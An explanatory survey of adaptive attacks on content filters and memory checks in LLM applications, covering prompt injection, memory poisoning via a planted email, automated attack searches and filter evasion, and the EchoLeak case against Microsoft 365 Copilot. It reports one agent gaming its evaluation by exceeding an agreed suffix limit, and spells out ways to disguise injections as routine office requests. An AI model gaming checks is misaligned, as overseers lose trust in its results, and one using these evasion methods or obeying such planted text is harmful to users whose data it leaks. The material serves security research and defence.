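# Adaptive attacks on content filters and memory checks in LLM applications

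## Background: filters, memory and attackers who adapt

A content filter labels the input or output of a large language model (LLM) as allowed or blocked. Developers add these filters to chatbots, coding assistants and other LLM applications, which are programs built around an LLM, often with tools, outside data and stored memory. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or optimises the attack against the specific defence in place, for instance by rewording a malicious message until the filter accepts it.

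The problem now extends to the memory of agents, which are LLM applications that choose and carry out actions through tools. Many agents save notes in one session for use in later ones, so an attacker who plants a false note can affect what the agent does long after the original message is gone. Some developers therefore add memory checks, meaning any test of a memory record when the agent writes it, retrieves it or acts on it. Before LLMs existed, security researchers had already studied how attackers adapt to intrusion detectors, spam filters and image classifiers.

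### One email and the places to stop it

An email assistant might read its user's mailbox, send messages on request, keep a memory across sessions and have a content filter. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) built a similar test application on GPT-4, with tools for reading and sending email, an address book and a simple store of notes.

A stranger now sends the user an email that looks like routine business correspondence. It contains a passage meant to make the assistant copy the user's financial messages to an address the stranger controls.

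When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail and the assistant fetches the message, a filter on the *input* can examine the text before the model reads it, but only if the developer has routed incoming mail through the filter. Greshake and colleagues found a gap of this kind in Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known kind of rule-breaking prompt, but the model followed such prompts when they reached it indirectly, in content it was reading.

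A filter on the *output* can examine the model's summary before the user sees it. In this case the summary is accurate and harmless, so the filter has nothing to block.

The next step is the *memory write*, in which the assistant decides whether the email contains anything worth keeping. The memory systems that *MemPoison* (2026) targets extract selected content and rewrite it before storing it. A check at this point may therefore have only a short note about where the user's accountant likes to receive documents, without the wording that might have made the email look odd.

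Weeks later the user asks for help with a tax return. In the *retrieval* step, the assistant searches its memory for related notes and gives the planted record to the model. The topic of tax is the trigger, the cue that brings a poisoned record back, and the forwarding instruction is the payload, the harmful content it carries. A check at retrieval could test where the record came from if the system had kept its provenance, a history of where the content originated and which steps it passed through. Often no such check exists. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of how hostile content enters agent memory, describes long-term entries as persisting across sessions and coming back with no verification of their origin.

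Last, the model calls the tool that sends mail. A check on the *action* can examine the recipient and the contents regardless of what text led to the call. It can also apply information-flow control, which uses rules enforced outside the model to limit where data from each source may go and which actions that data may influence.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) is a benchmark that tests nearly this scenario. A crafted email plants the payload, which lies dormant until a later session in which the user discusses finance, health, law, tax or identity. *PerMIT* (2026), which tests a memory defence on the same benchmark, explicitly assumes that the user is trustworthy and that the attacker controls only content the agent reads through its tools. The attacker therefore needs no password and no direct access to the memory store.

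### Who attacks whom, and for how long

A jailbreak is input a user gives a model to make it produce what its developer forbids. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that a third party places in data the model reads, to make it act against its user's intent. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and add that jailbreaks are usually meant to produce generally harmful material, whereas injections target a specific user's data, files or accounts.

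Memory poisoning means getting false or malicious content into an agent's long-term memory so that it affects later sessions. The stranger's email is a prompt injection when it arrives and becomes memory poisoning once the assistant saves something from it. Attackers can also plant malicious records through ordinary queries to the agent, as in MINJA, an attack cited in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026).

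The three differ in how long they last. A jailbreak normally ends with the conversation, and an injection works for as long as the text stays in the model's context. A poisoned record stays until somebody deletes it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), another benchmark of these attacks, observes that such a record can outlive both the message and the session that produced it. Greshake and colleagues had already shown the mechanism in 2023. Their test application read an injection and stored part of it in its notes. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and then the injection took effect again. The payload was harmless (it made the assistant talk like a pirate) and all the content was staged, so the demonstration showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

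Who makes a request matters a great deal in filtering. A request for bomb-making instructions looks bad whoever types it, but a request to forward a document is ordinary from the user and hostile from a stranger, even when the wording is the same.

### Measuring attacks and filters

A static attack is a fixed text written without regard to the defence being tested. Researchers like static attacks because they can collect them once and reuse them against any defence, but the results can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each one. Earlier evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

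That figure is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts or of test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. Its meaning depends on which of the two is counted. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues report 69% for an automated search and 100% for human attackers, who came from a competition with over 500 participants. The 100% pools the human attackers' results, so the group could reach it even if most of their messages failed.

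Evaluating a defence also requires deciding what counts as a successful attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers often leave this decision to another LLM. Many of these graders count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless. An attack can also fool both the defence and the grader, and a developer who builds the same grader into the defence will get a perfect score by construction. These problems are worst for jailbreaks, where harm is a matter of judgement. It is easier to judge whether the email assistant sent a tax document to the wrong address, because one can check the log.

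The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that a filter or memory check blocks. Many filters compute a score and block whatever lies above a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate items. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, ask researchers to report at least the share of attacks that a detector catches at a false positive rate of 1%. On one set of photographs, detectors they tested could catch 70% of attacks only by rejecting 40% of the normal images.

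### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With full access, usually called white-box, the attacker has the model's parameters, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. With access to scores, the attacker can send any input and see the probabilities behind the answer. With access to outputs only, the attacker sees just the final text or label. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly classifies attackers by their knowledge as white-, gray- or black-box.

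The stranger in the running example can open an account with the same product and send test emails to it. Without that account, the stranger would seem to be at the bottom of this scale, or below it, since only the user can see how their assistant behaves. If the developer relies on a filter whose parameters are public, the stranger can download it and study it with full access.

A defence should hold up even when the attacker knows its design, a long-standing security principle that Nasr and colleagues cite from Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers. The defence can still rely on a secret key, because its owner can replace the key after a leak. Wagner and Soto (2002) gave the practical reason for the principle in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*: once many sites run the same detector, its source code will be very hard to keep from leaking. Nasr and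 colleagues also assume the attacker has plenty of computing power. Real attackers have limited budgets, and Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence may work by making attacks require too much computation, but they do not consider a few days on commodity hardware too much.

### Mimicry, good words and ten broken detectors

Wagner and Soto studied pH, a research detector that monitored system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open files, start processes and so on. Broadly, pH learned which sequences of six consecutive calls a program makes in normal use and reacted to unfamiliar ones. A mimicry attack does its damage through a sequence of calls that the detector accepts as normal.

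The paper states the condition for such an attack exactly. Let *A* be the set of call sequences that raise no alarm, and *M* the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack exists if and only if

*A* ∩ *M* ≠ ∅.

*M* is large because an attacker can pad the harmful calls with others that have no effect, and nearly every system call can serve as padding. Wagner and Soto described both sets as finite automata (simple machines that accept or reject a sequence step by step), so a program could search the overlap in under a second.

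They tried this on a published exploit against a file-transfer server, which pH detected in its original form. The search first found no overlap, because three of the exploit's calls never appeared in the server's normal records. They then dropped those calls and settled for a different kind of damage that did not need them. After a few hours of work, they had a sequence of more than a hundred calls, eight of them from the attack, with no mismatches. They tested only one exploit on one server against one detector. They checked the sequence offline, with a stricter checker than pH, and never ran it against a protected machine. They say the result shows a risk but doesn't measure its size.

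Spam brought the same idea to text. A statistical spam filter of the common "naive Bayes" type adds up evidence word by word, and blocks a message when the sum

log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σᵢ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legit)]

passes a threshold. Words that are more frequent in legitimate mail contribute negative terms. A spammer can therefore leave the advertisement as it is and add such words until the total falls low enough. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words this takes, using filters trained on half a million Hotmail messages. They compared the naive Bayes filter with a maximum entropy filter, which also sums word weights but learns them differently.

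A spammer who had no access to the filter, and chose words by comparing public collections of spam and ordinary English, had to add about 112 words per message to get half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter, and 149 for a maximum entropy filter. When the spammer could send the filter 3,000 to 4,000 test messages, the numbers fell to 59 and 20, and with 60,000 to 70,000 they fell to 29 and 9. Feedback clearly helps the spammer, even when it is only "spam" or "not spam". The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary mail, but it was easier to beat for a spammer who could query it, because it gave some words very large weights.

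Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining helped. After they retrained the filters on attacked messages, both blocked about as much spam as before the attack. The experiment was preliminary, and the remedy depends on defenders retraining faster than spammers find new words, which Lowd and Meek say they assume "(and hope!)". They were skeptical of looking for suspicious lists of unrelated words instead, writing in 2005 that an attacker could use a language model to turn such a list into plausible sentences.

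By 2017 the targets were image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that it looks much the same to a person, but the classifier labels it differently. Attempts to make classifiers label such images correctly had largely failed, so researchers proposed detecting and rejecting them instead. Carlini and Wagner tested ten of these detectors against three attackers: one unaware of the detector, one who knew its type but not its parameters, and one who knew both.

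Two of the detectors caught about 98% of the unaware attacker's images of handwritten digits. Against the fully informed attacker they caught none, and the attacker had to distort the images only about 10% more than without a detector. For one of the two, a separate network that flags suspicious images, the method was to merge classifier and detector into a single function. Suppose the classifier gives a score *Z*ᵢ(x) to each of its *N* ordinary classes, and the detector gives a score *D*(x) that is positive when it flags the image. Carlini and Wagner added a class *N*+1, "adversarial", with the score

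(*D*(x) + 1) · maxᵢ *Z*ᵢ(x).

The merged function outputs the added class when the detector flags the image, and the classifier's ordinary label otherwise. An existing attack algorithm that targets a particular ordinary label on this function therefore has to fool the classifier and the detector at once.

The same method failed at first against a detector that randomly switched off parts of the network and measured how much the answers varied. The detector still caught 60% of the images. Carlini and Wagner worked out why their objective suited the search poorly and replaced it. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time, though it needed more distortion than any other detector had required. A researcher who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported a fairly strong defence.

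In each of these cases the attacker tries to evade the detector as well as cause harm. The detectors relied on real regularities in attacks by people who were not trying to avoid detection, and those regularities faded once attackers tried to evade it. How far this can go depends on how much the harmful and the acceptable overlap, as in Wagner and Soto's *A* and *M*.

Attackers have more freedom with text for an LLM than they had with pixels or system calls. Image research usually limited how far an attacker could alter a picture, whereas Rando and colleagues note that LLM studies almost always let the attacker write anything. Searching for attacks automatically is harder, though, because a sentence can't be changed in tiny continuous steps as a pixel can. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks by hand than automated methods do.

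## How an adaptive attack searches for text that passes

Manual and automated searches for attacks follow much the same routine. Nasr and colleagues, who published their study of 12 defences at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, describe it as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each one by trying it on the target or a substitute, selects the most promising, and updates whatever produced the candidates. The attacker may update the text itself, a pool of earlier attempts, or the parameters of a model that writes attacks. In their view, a defence that fails against any adaptive version of this loop is not robust.

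### The attacker's objective

In the email example, let *x* be the text the stranger writes, *p*(*x*) the probability that the assistant forwards the financial messages after reading it, *s*(*x*) the filter's score for the text, and *τ* the threshold at which the filter blocks. The stranger's problem is to

maximise *p*(*x*) subject to *s*(*x*) < *τ*.

Without a filter, only *p*(*x*) matters, and a blunt command works if the model obeys it. If a filter catches blunt commands, the attacker has to choose from texts the filter scores low. Developers usually train filters on examples of malicious and legitimate text, so most low-scoring texts resemble the legitimate examples.

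An idealised filter makes this exact. Suppose its score compares how probable the text is among malicious messages and among legitimate ones:

*s*(*x*) = log [P(*x* | malicious) / P(*x* | legitimate)].

The condition *s*(*x*) < *τ* is then the same as

P(*x* | legitimate) > e^(−*τ*) · P(*x* | malicious).

At *τ* = 0, a text passes only if it is more probable as a legitimate message than as a malicious one. If the developer lowers *τ* to make the filter stricter, the text has to be even more typical of legitimate mail.

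Real filters only estimate this ratio, so an attacker can also exploit their mistakes with text that looks odd to a person but gets a low score. Nasr and colleagues ran an automated search that tried encodings, misspellings, several languages, and disguises such as fake system logs. But when they fed the filter's score back into the search, many of the texts that got through were not obviously harmful. One read like a reminder about a company's record-keeping rules. They argue that the filters could not flag such texts, especially out of context, without blocking considerably more legitimate ones.

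A search program is easier to run when it has a single number to improve. One standard way to get it is to turn the constraint into a penalty:

*J*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) − *λ* · max(0, *s*(*x*) − *τ*),

where *λ* sets how much each point above the threshold costs. Nasr and colleagues did something similar against a detector that asks a second model to repeat a secret word after reading the input, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. Their score added up two terms, one for getting the target to give the attacker's answer and one for getting the second model to repeat the word. Carlini and Wagner's merged function for images had the same purpose.

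### An advertisement in three rounds

Suppose a garden shop wants to get an advertisement past a spam filter that blocks anything scoring 0.50 or more. The shop can see the score, and it asks ten people whether they understood the offer. The numbers are invented.

| Round | Candidate | Filter score | Readers who understood the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | "SALE!!! Garden chairs HALF PRICE, buy NOW" | 0.94 | 10 |
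| 1 | The same words without capitals or exclamation marks | 0.71 | 10 |
| 1 | "A few thoughts on sitting outdoors" | 0.06 | 0 |
| 2 | "Our garden chairs are half price until Friday" | 0.56 | 10 |
| 2 | "Garden chairs at a friendlier price" | 0.44 | 5 |
| 3 | A newsletter with opening hours, a planting tip and a line about half-price chairs | 0.31 | 9 |

In round 1 the message about sitting outdoors passes easily, but it no longer advertises anything. The filter still blocks the calmer version of the original, but the shop keeps that version and rewords it further. Round 2 produces one clear message that narrowly fails and one vague message that passes. In round 3 the shop keeps the clear sentence and surrounds it with typical newsletter material.

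The winning text now closely resembles a newsletter that customers might have asked for. The filter's owner could lower the threshold to 0.30, but would then block real newsletters with similar scores. If the filter had returned only "blocked" or "passed", it would have returned "blocked" for both the original and the calmer version in round 1, and the shop would not have known that dropping the capitals had helped.

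### Four ways to run the search

Nasr and colleagues group attacks on LLMs into four families. The costs and results below are from their study.

| Family | Access needed | Cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | The model's parameters | About 256,000 queries for a suffix of 20 tokens, with the best-known method | Unreliable on text |
| Reinforcement learning | Outputs and a score, which for some defences used token probabilities | 160 attempts per test case, plus training of the attacker model | Often very effective, but can exploit flaws in the score |
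| Evolutionary search with an LLM | Outputs, and the filter's score where there is one | Up to 800 queries per scenario; medians of 13 to 110 where it succeeded | Succeeded in 69% of 29 scenarios that people also attacked |
| People | A web page showing what the agent did | $20,000 in prizes, plus the participants' time | Best individual succeeded in 75% of the same 29, and the group in all of them |

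Attacks on image models needed only *gradients*, which a program can follow in many tiny steps. These simple programs broke image defences far more effectively than people could, so researchers tried the same method on LLMs.

A model represents text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and each token as a list of numbers. An attacker with the model's parameters can use the gradient to compute how those numbers should change, but the result usually matches no token in the vocabulary. The attacker then has to switch to a real token, and because the gradient describes only very small changes, it may not accurately predict the effect of such a large one. Small changes in wording can also shift a model's behaviour a great deal, in ways that are hard to predict.

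The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), works around this by using the gradient only to shortlist token replacements. It then runs the model on the shortlisted ones and keeps the replacement that helps most. The usual aim is to force a fixed reply. If the reply consists of tokens *t*₁, …, *t*ₜ, the attack looks for a suffix *x* that minimises

*L*(*x*) = −Σᵢ log P(*t*ᵢ | *x*, *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁),

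the "token-forcing loss", as *Claudini* (2026) defines it in a study of such algorithms. The loss is low when the model is likely to produce exactly that reply. All these extra runs of the model make the method expensive. Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one of their 12 defences, a protective prompt, where the attack succeeded on 96% of test cases and reinforcement learning on 98%. So gradients can work when the attacker has the parameters, but they recommend the methods that write text directly.

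In *reinforcement learning*, an LLM writes a candidate, receives the target's response and a score, and tries again, up to five times in a session. Training then adjusts the LLM's parameters so that it more often writes texts like those that scored well. Nasr and colleagues also gave it the section of the published paper that explained each defence. Against the secret-word detector, its scores stayed low until a few attempts got partly through, then rose abruptly, and it eventually produced a text that exploited details of the mechanism. However, a high score does not always mean that an attack has succeeded. In another case, the LLM learned to repeat a string many times, which raised the score because language models tend to echo repeated text, but revealed nothing useful about the defence. The researchers checked successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

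*Evolutionary search* keeps a pool of past attempts, picks some of them, and asks an LLM to write improved versions. Nasr and colleagues sorted the pool by properties such as length and kept the best attempt of each kind, so that the search would not settle on one style too early. The attacker does not need the target's parameters or any training. The search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, and the choice of evolutionary algorithm did not seem to matter much.

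*People* in the competition wrote one attempt at a time and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) was a similar public challenge built around email. Participants saw whether their attempts had worked and refined them, and the organisers strengthened the defences between the two phases. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, people's lead over the search was smaller than the group's perfect result suggests, because only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios and the search did better than two of them. The search also had only one run at each scenario, and its results varied a lot from run to run.

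### What feedback contributes

An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack succeeded cannot tell how close a failed attempt came. Nasr and colleagues write that such a yes-or-no score essentially turns the process into a random search. The spammers in Lowd and Meek's study learned more from a yes-or-no verdict because they could change a message one word at a time and see which word changed the verdict. This is harder to do with text that must also change a model's behavior.

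One remedy is to grade failed attempts, which gives the search something to improve even when no attempt has passed. Nasr and colleagues had a separate LLM read the target's response and rate each attempt from 1 to 10. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) computes the attacker's reward by comparing each new attempt with the best one so far on the same example.

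An attacker can also get the missing detail by watching what the agent does. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) gives its automated attacker a single success-or-failure signal and a transcript of the user's request, the agent's tool calls, the results and the agent's visible replies. A judge model comments on the transcript, and another LLM uses those comments to revise the failed attempts. Damianakis and Psounis call these assumptions deliberately generous, since a real attacker rarely knows so much and risks discovery with every failure.

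*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers on an automated attacker, compared two ways for an LLM to use the same number of queries. The LLM either made independent attempts or made them in sequence and could read the results of earlier ones. The sequential attacker broke more test cases, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

### A benchmark of repeated attempts

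*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures how much attackers gain from repeated rounds. In each of its benchmark's 21 scenarios, a model has a role and a task, such as extracting action items from a meeting, and the attacker controls one part of the input. A program checks the response for a specific violation, such as a model acting as a conference reviewer accepting a paper whose scores are too low. The models have no tools and no separate filter protects them, so the benchmark tests the search against the models' own resistance.

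Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. Each pairing fought five battles per scenario, for a total of 945 battles of up to 15 rounds each. The attacker could see its earlier attempts, the responses and the checker's feedback, while the defender started fresh every round. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of battles in which at least one attempt succeeded.

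| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Each column represents a defender. The overall rate was still rising at round 15. In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Jain and colleagues report slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%, and the same 0–1% for a single round.

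An attacker with 15 attempts would succeed more often than one with a single attempt, even if it learned nothing between attempts. To separate the effect of learning from that of extra attempts, Jain and colleagues ran a smaller test in which every attacker had 15 attempts but only some could see what had happened in earlier ones. Attackers with the history won 13 of 36 battles, and those without it won none. This is good evidence that learning matters, but the test covered only three scenarios, and Opus was the attacker in 11 of the 13 wins.

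The gap between one round and 15 may be larger than in a typical LLM application, because Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios partly to let successful attacks emerge over several rounds. The results also depended on which model attacked. Across all defenders, Opus won 53 of its 315 battles and GPT-5.4 won 17. An LLM may also refuse to write some attacks that a person would try.

In a separate test on three scenarios, the attackers won 31 of 54 battles when the defender started afresh each time, but only 17 of 54 when it could see the earlier rounds. An email assistant that handles every message separately is closer to the first condition, because it can't compare an odd email with similar ones that came before.

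### When the target gives nothing back

An attacker who cannot see the target's responses can still search against a substitute, such as a test account or a similar public model, and hope that the text they find also works on the target.

Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful battles. The replayed sequences succeeded in 67.2% of trials against the model they were written for and in 11.8% against the other two models. Transfer also depended heavily on direction. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those that had beaten Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. All of these attacks had already worked once, so an untested attack would presumably do worse.

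Wallace and colleagues likewise found that attacks tailored to one model did not always work on others. Attackers can overcome much of this problem by practising on a closer substitute for the target. Wallace and colleagues gave their attacker a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and a simulation in which to practise. After testing many messages there, it attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. This result covers only one agent, and the attacker had a simulation built for the purpose. The stranger with an account on the user's email product would have a similar substitute to practise on.

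### Automated attackers in 2026

The attacker in that test was GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained by self-play against a group of models that were training at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid attack, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks and finishing their original tasks. In earlier trials with only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of tricks, but with many defenders it had to probe each one for its weakness. OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent production models.

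During training, the attacker could change only material that an outsider might plausibly control, such as one search result or the body of an email. Automatic checks rejected any other change. Without such limits, a program can succeed by editing parts of the system that no real attacker could reach.

Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, and GPT-Red succeeded in more of them than the human competitors had. In the earlier results of Nasr and colleagues, the best person still did better than the search. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red isn't better than people in general, since people may find kinds of attack or scenarios that it misses.

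The same paper reports that GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6, a newer model, in the same kind of scenario. However, OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so this result measures how well the model resists an attacker whose attacks it was trained on. GPT-5.6 also withstood every human-written attack from the competition, but those attacks were static. A test by an independent attacker with a large budget would be more convincing, and Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as far from solved.

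*Claudini* automates the design of the attack algorithms themselves. The researchers gave AI agents more than 30 published gradient methods and had them repeatedly write and test new algorithms to improve on these. The best new algorithm got 80% of 40 test queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past an open safety filter, compared with 48% for the best existing one. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, its success rate was 100%, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning.

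The agents had developed the prompt-injection algorithm on unrelated models. It also worked on the final target, where the researchers used it to optimise new attack text with full access to the model's parameters. Once one agent ran out of real improvements, it began to game the evaluation, for instance by lengthening the suffix beyond the agreed limit. Most of the real gain came from recombining and tuning known methods, with few new ideas. Testing an open filter with existing gradient attacks therefore understates what an attacker with the parameters can do.

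Each attempt also takes less computing time than before. With training included, Damianakis and Psounis put one attempt by AutoPI at 0.6 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 seconds for three other recent attackers. Their main concern is the variety of attacks. A search rewarded only for success keeps reusing what worked before, so it can achieve a high attack success rate with two or three tricks and leave the rest untested. AutoPI instead works through a published list of 132 ways to construct an injection, then reworks the ones that fail. Against an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, it found a working attack for over 90% of the list's broader techniques, while none of the other attackers they ran exceeded 65%.

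An incomplete search can mislead the defender. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which developers added automatically generated attacks to a model's training, but the attacks clustered around two templates. Afterwards, the success rate of a different family of attacks rose slightly, from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also cite tests of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. When the testers restricted the attacker to a single technique, the model withstood the attacks in only 36%. The general attacker could also have used that technique, but had not explored it thoroughly enough.

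## What each kind of content filter looks for, and how it was evaded

A content filter needs a signal that distinguishes malicious text from legitimate text. Developers have tried using wording similar to that of known attacks, low probability under a language model, a second LLM's classification of the text, and changes in a model's behavior after it reads the text.

Much of the evidence on how well these signals withstand attacks comes from Nasr and colleagues' study of 12 defences. Six are detectors, three add protective wording to the prompt, and three train the model on examples of attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded in at least about 95% of test cases against the defences that add wording, and in at least 96% against those that train the model.

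Nasr and colleagues tested five of the six detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles calendars, messages or travel bookings while some of the data it reads contains an injection. They ran their evolutionary search on 80 test cases, each combining a user's task with an attacker's task. The ASR here is the share of these cases in which the search found a text that made the agent do the attacker's task. They tested the sixth detector, Data Sentinel, with their reinforcement-learning attack on a benchmark without tools. The roughly 500 competition participants also worked on AgentDojo scenarios, without knowing whether a defence was running. As a group, they were more successful than the search on the scenarios common to both.

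Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence on the benchmark its developers had used, and they warn that the figures are not necessarily comparable across defences. Small differences mean little even within AgentDojo, because one test case accounts for more than a percentage point and the search gave quite different results from run to run.

### Small trained classifiers

Many developers place a small classifier in front of the main model. Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard all start from a language model of the BERT family, which is much smaller than a chatbot and better suited to labelling text than to writing it. The developers train it further on harmless prompts and known attacks until it produces a score *z*(*x*) for any text *x*, which a standard formula turns into a probability:

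P(malicious | *x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*(*x*))).

The filter blocks the text if this probability passes a threshold, often 0.5. With enough suitable examples, *z*(*x*) approximates the log ratio of the idealised filter described earlier, plus a constant that depends on how many examples of each kind the developer used. Google's Model Armor does the same job, but it is proprietary, so outsiders do not know how it classifies text.

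A classifier of this kind works only as far as future attacks resemble its training examples. It may also learn a cruder rule than its developers intended. *InjecGuard* (2024), a study of filters that block too much, found that Protect AI's detector and PromptGuard had both learned to treat words common in injections, such as "ignore", as signs of an attack. Both blocked a harmless sentence that contained "ignore". Attackers can exploit this shortcut by choosing other words.

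The table shows Nasr and colleagues' results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The static attack is a single standard template included in AgentDojo, and the last column is the share of the benchmark's ordinary tasks that the agent completed with the filter in place.

| Filter | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Median queries to first success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
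| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PromptGuard and Model Armor did little to stop even the static template, which had been public for some time. A developer could miss this weakness by testing a filter only with an agent running on GPT-5 Mini, where the template failed every time even without a filter. The attack success rate would be zero, and the developer might credit the filter.

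PIGuard did best, but at a high price: the agent completed only about half as many tasks as it did without a filter. Its developers had set out to reduce exactly this kind of over-blocking. Nasr and colleagues doubt that its advantage would survive if someone tuned it to a false positive rate that users would accept. Strictness can't be the whole explanation, though, since Protect AI's detector cost just as many tasks and stopped far fewer attacks. (Its figure leaves out some test cases, because the detector mistook the secret that the attacker wanted for an attack and removed it.)

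The filters slowed the search. The median number of queries was 1.6 to 3.5 times that for the unprotected agent, but still only a few dozen. Nasr and colleagues also report that their attacks kept working against several filters combined. They still see some value in filters, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

These searches had access to the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker often cannot see. Competition participants saw only what the agent did, but still produced 123 successful injections against the filters in the strictest setting. Their success rates per submission are harder to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a filter and 23.8% with PromptGuard. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. A likelier reason for the higher rate is that the competition paid for the shortest successful text, so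 people who had found one kept submitting trimmed versions.

An attacker who has the filter's parameters can do better still. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences against an attacker with full access to both the agent and its defence. The test used 100 cases in which the agent receives an injected instruction to take a harmful action or steal data. The adaptive attacks succeeded in more than half of the cases against every defence. One of the defences, Protect AI's detector, caught 61% of the original injections. After the attacker adapted them, it caught 1% with one of the two agents and 10% with the other.

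Zhan and colleagues left the malicious instruction as it was and searched for a string of tokens to add to it. The string had to minimise

*L* = *α* · *L*(attack) + (1 − *α*) · *L*(detect),

where *L*(attack) is low when the agent is likely to start the attacker's tool call, *L*(detect) is low when the filter is likely to call the text harmless, and *α* sets the balance. Protect AI's detector and the agents split text into tokens differently, so the search could not follow both goals at once and took turns between them.

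Strings found this way often look like gibberish to a person, unlike the fluent messages that Nasr and colleagues found. So the same classifier can fail both on text unlike anything in its training and on text that looks normal. Zhan and colleagues ran both of their agents on small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are easier to attack than current commercial ones, and did not measure false positives. Neither study tested larger trained filters such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for jailbreaks.

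### Attacks that read like office routine

Nasr and colleagues print many of the texts that got past the filters, and a large share are dull. Some describe a company policy that requires the assistant to log an action or notify a colleague. Others present the attacker's task as a prerequisite for the user's own. For example, if the user asked who is coming to a meeting, the text may claim that the list is incomplete and that the full one is available only after a further step.

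This disguise gets past the filter because it contains no command to disregard the user, and it works on the agent because it looks like a necessary part of the job. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, as one of the prompting defences does, helps little because an agent trying to finish the user's task will still carry out a step that seems to help complete it.

Ordinary email often contains similar sentences. For example, a finance department tells staff to copy invoices to a new address, or a conference organiser asks speakers to confirm by email before the programme comes out. Whether such a message is an attack depends on who sent it and whether the policy exists, and a filter can't determine either from the text alone.

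In an invented example, a company receives 10,000 emails a day. Of these, 300 ask the reader to follow some procedure, and one of the 300 is an attack. A filter that blocks all 300 catches the attack and has a false positive rate of only about 3%, but the 299 legitimate messages it blocks are the ones people most need an assistant to handle. To catch the attack without blocking those messages, the filter has to find a difference in wording between them and the attack, and an adaptive attacker keeps rewriting the attack to remove such differences.

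### EchoLeak, a case from a commercial product

In 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security showed that an outsider could send an employee one email and later receive confidential data from the employee's files, without the employee clicking on anything. The attack worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Security's disclosure.

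Microsoft used a classifier to detect injections in incoming content. According to Reddy and Gujral, it would have flagged an email that openly told Copilot to ignore its instructions and send data somewhere. The researchers instead wrote the email as a normal business request to the human recipient. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and treated the request as addressed to itself.

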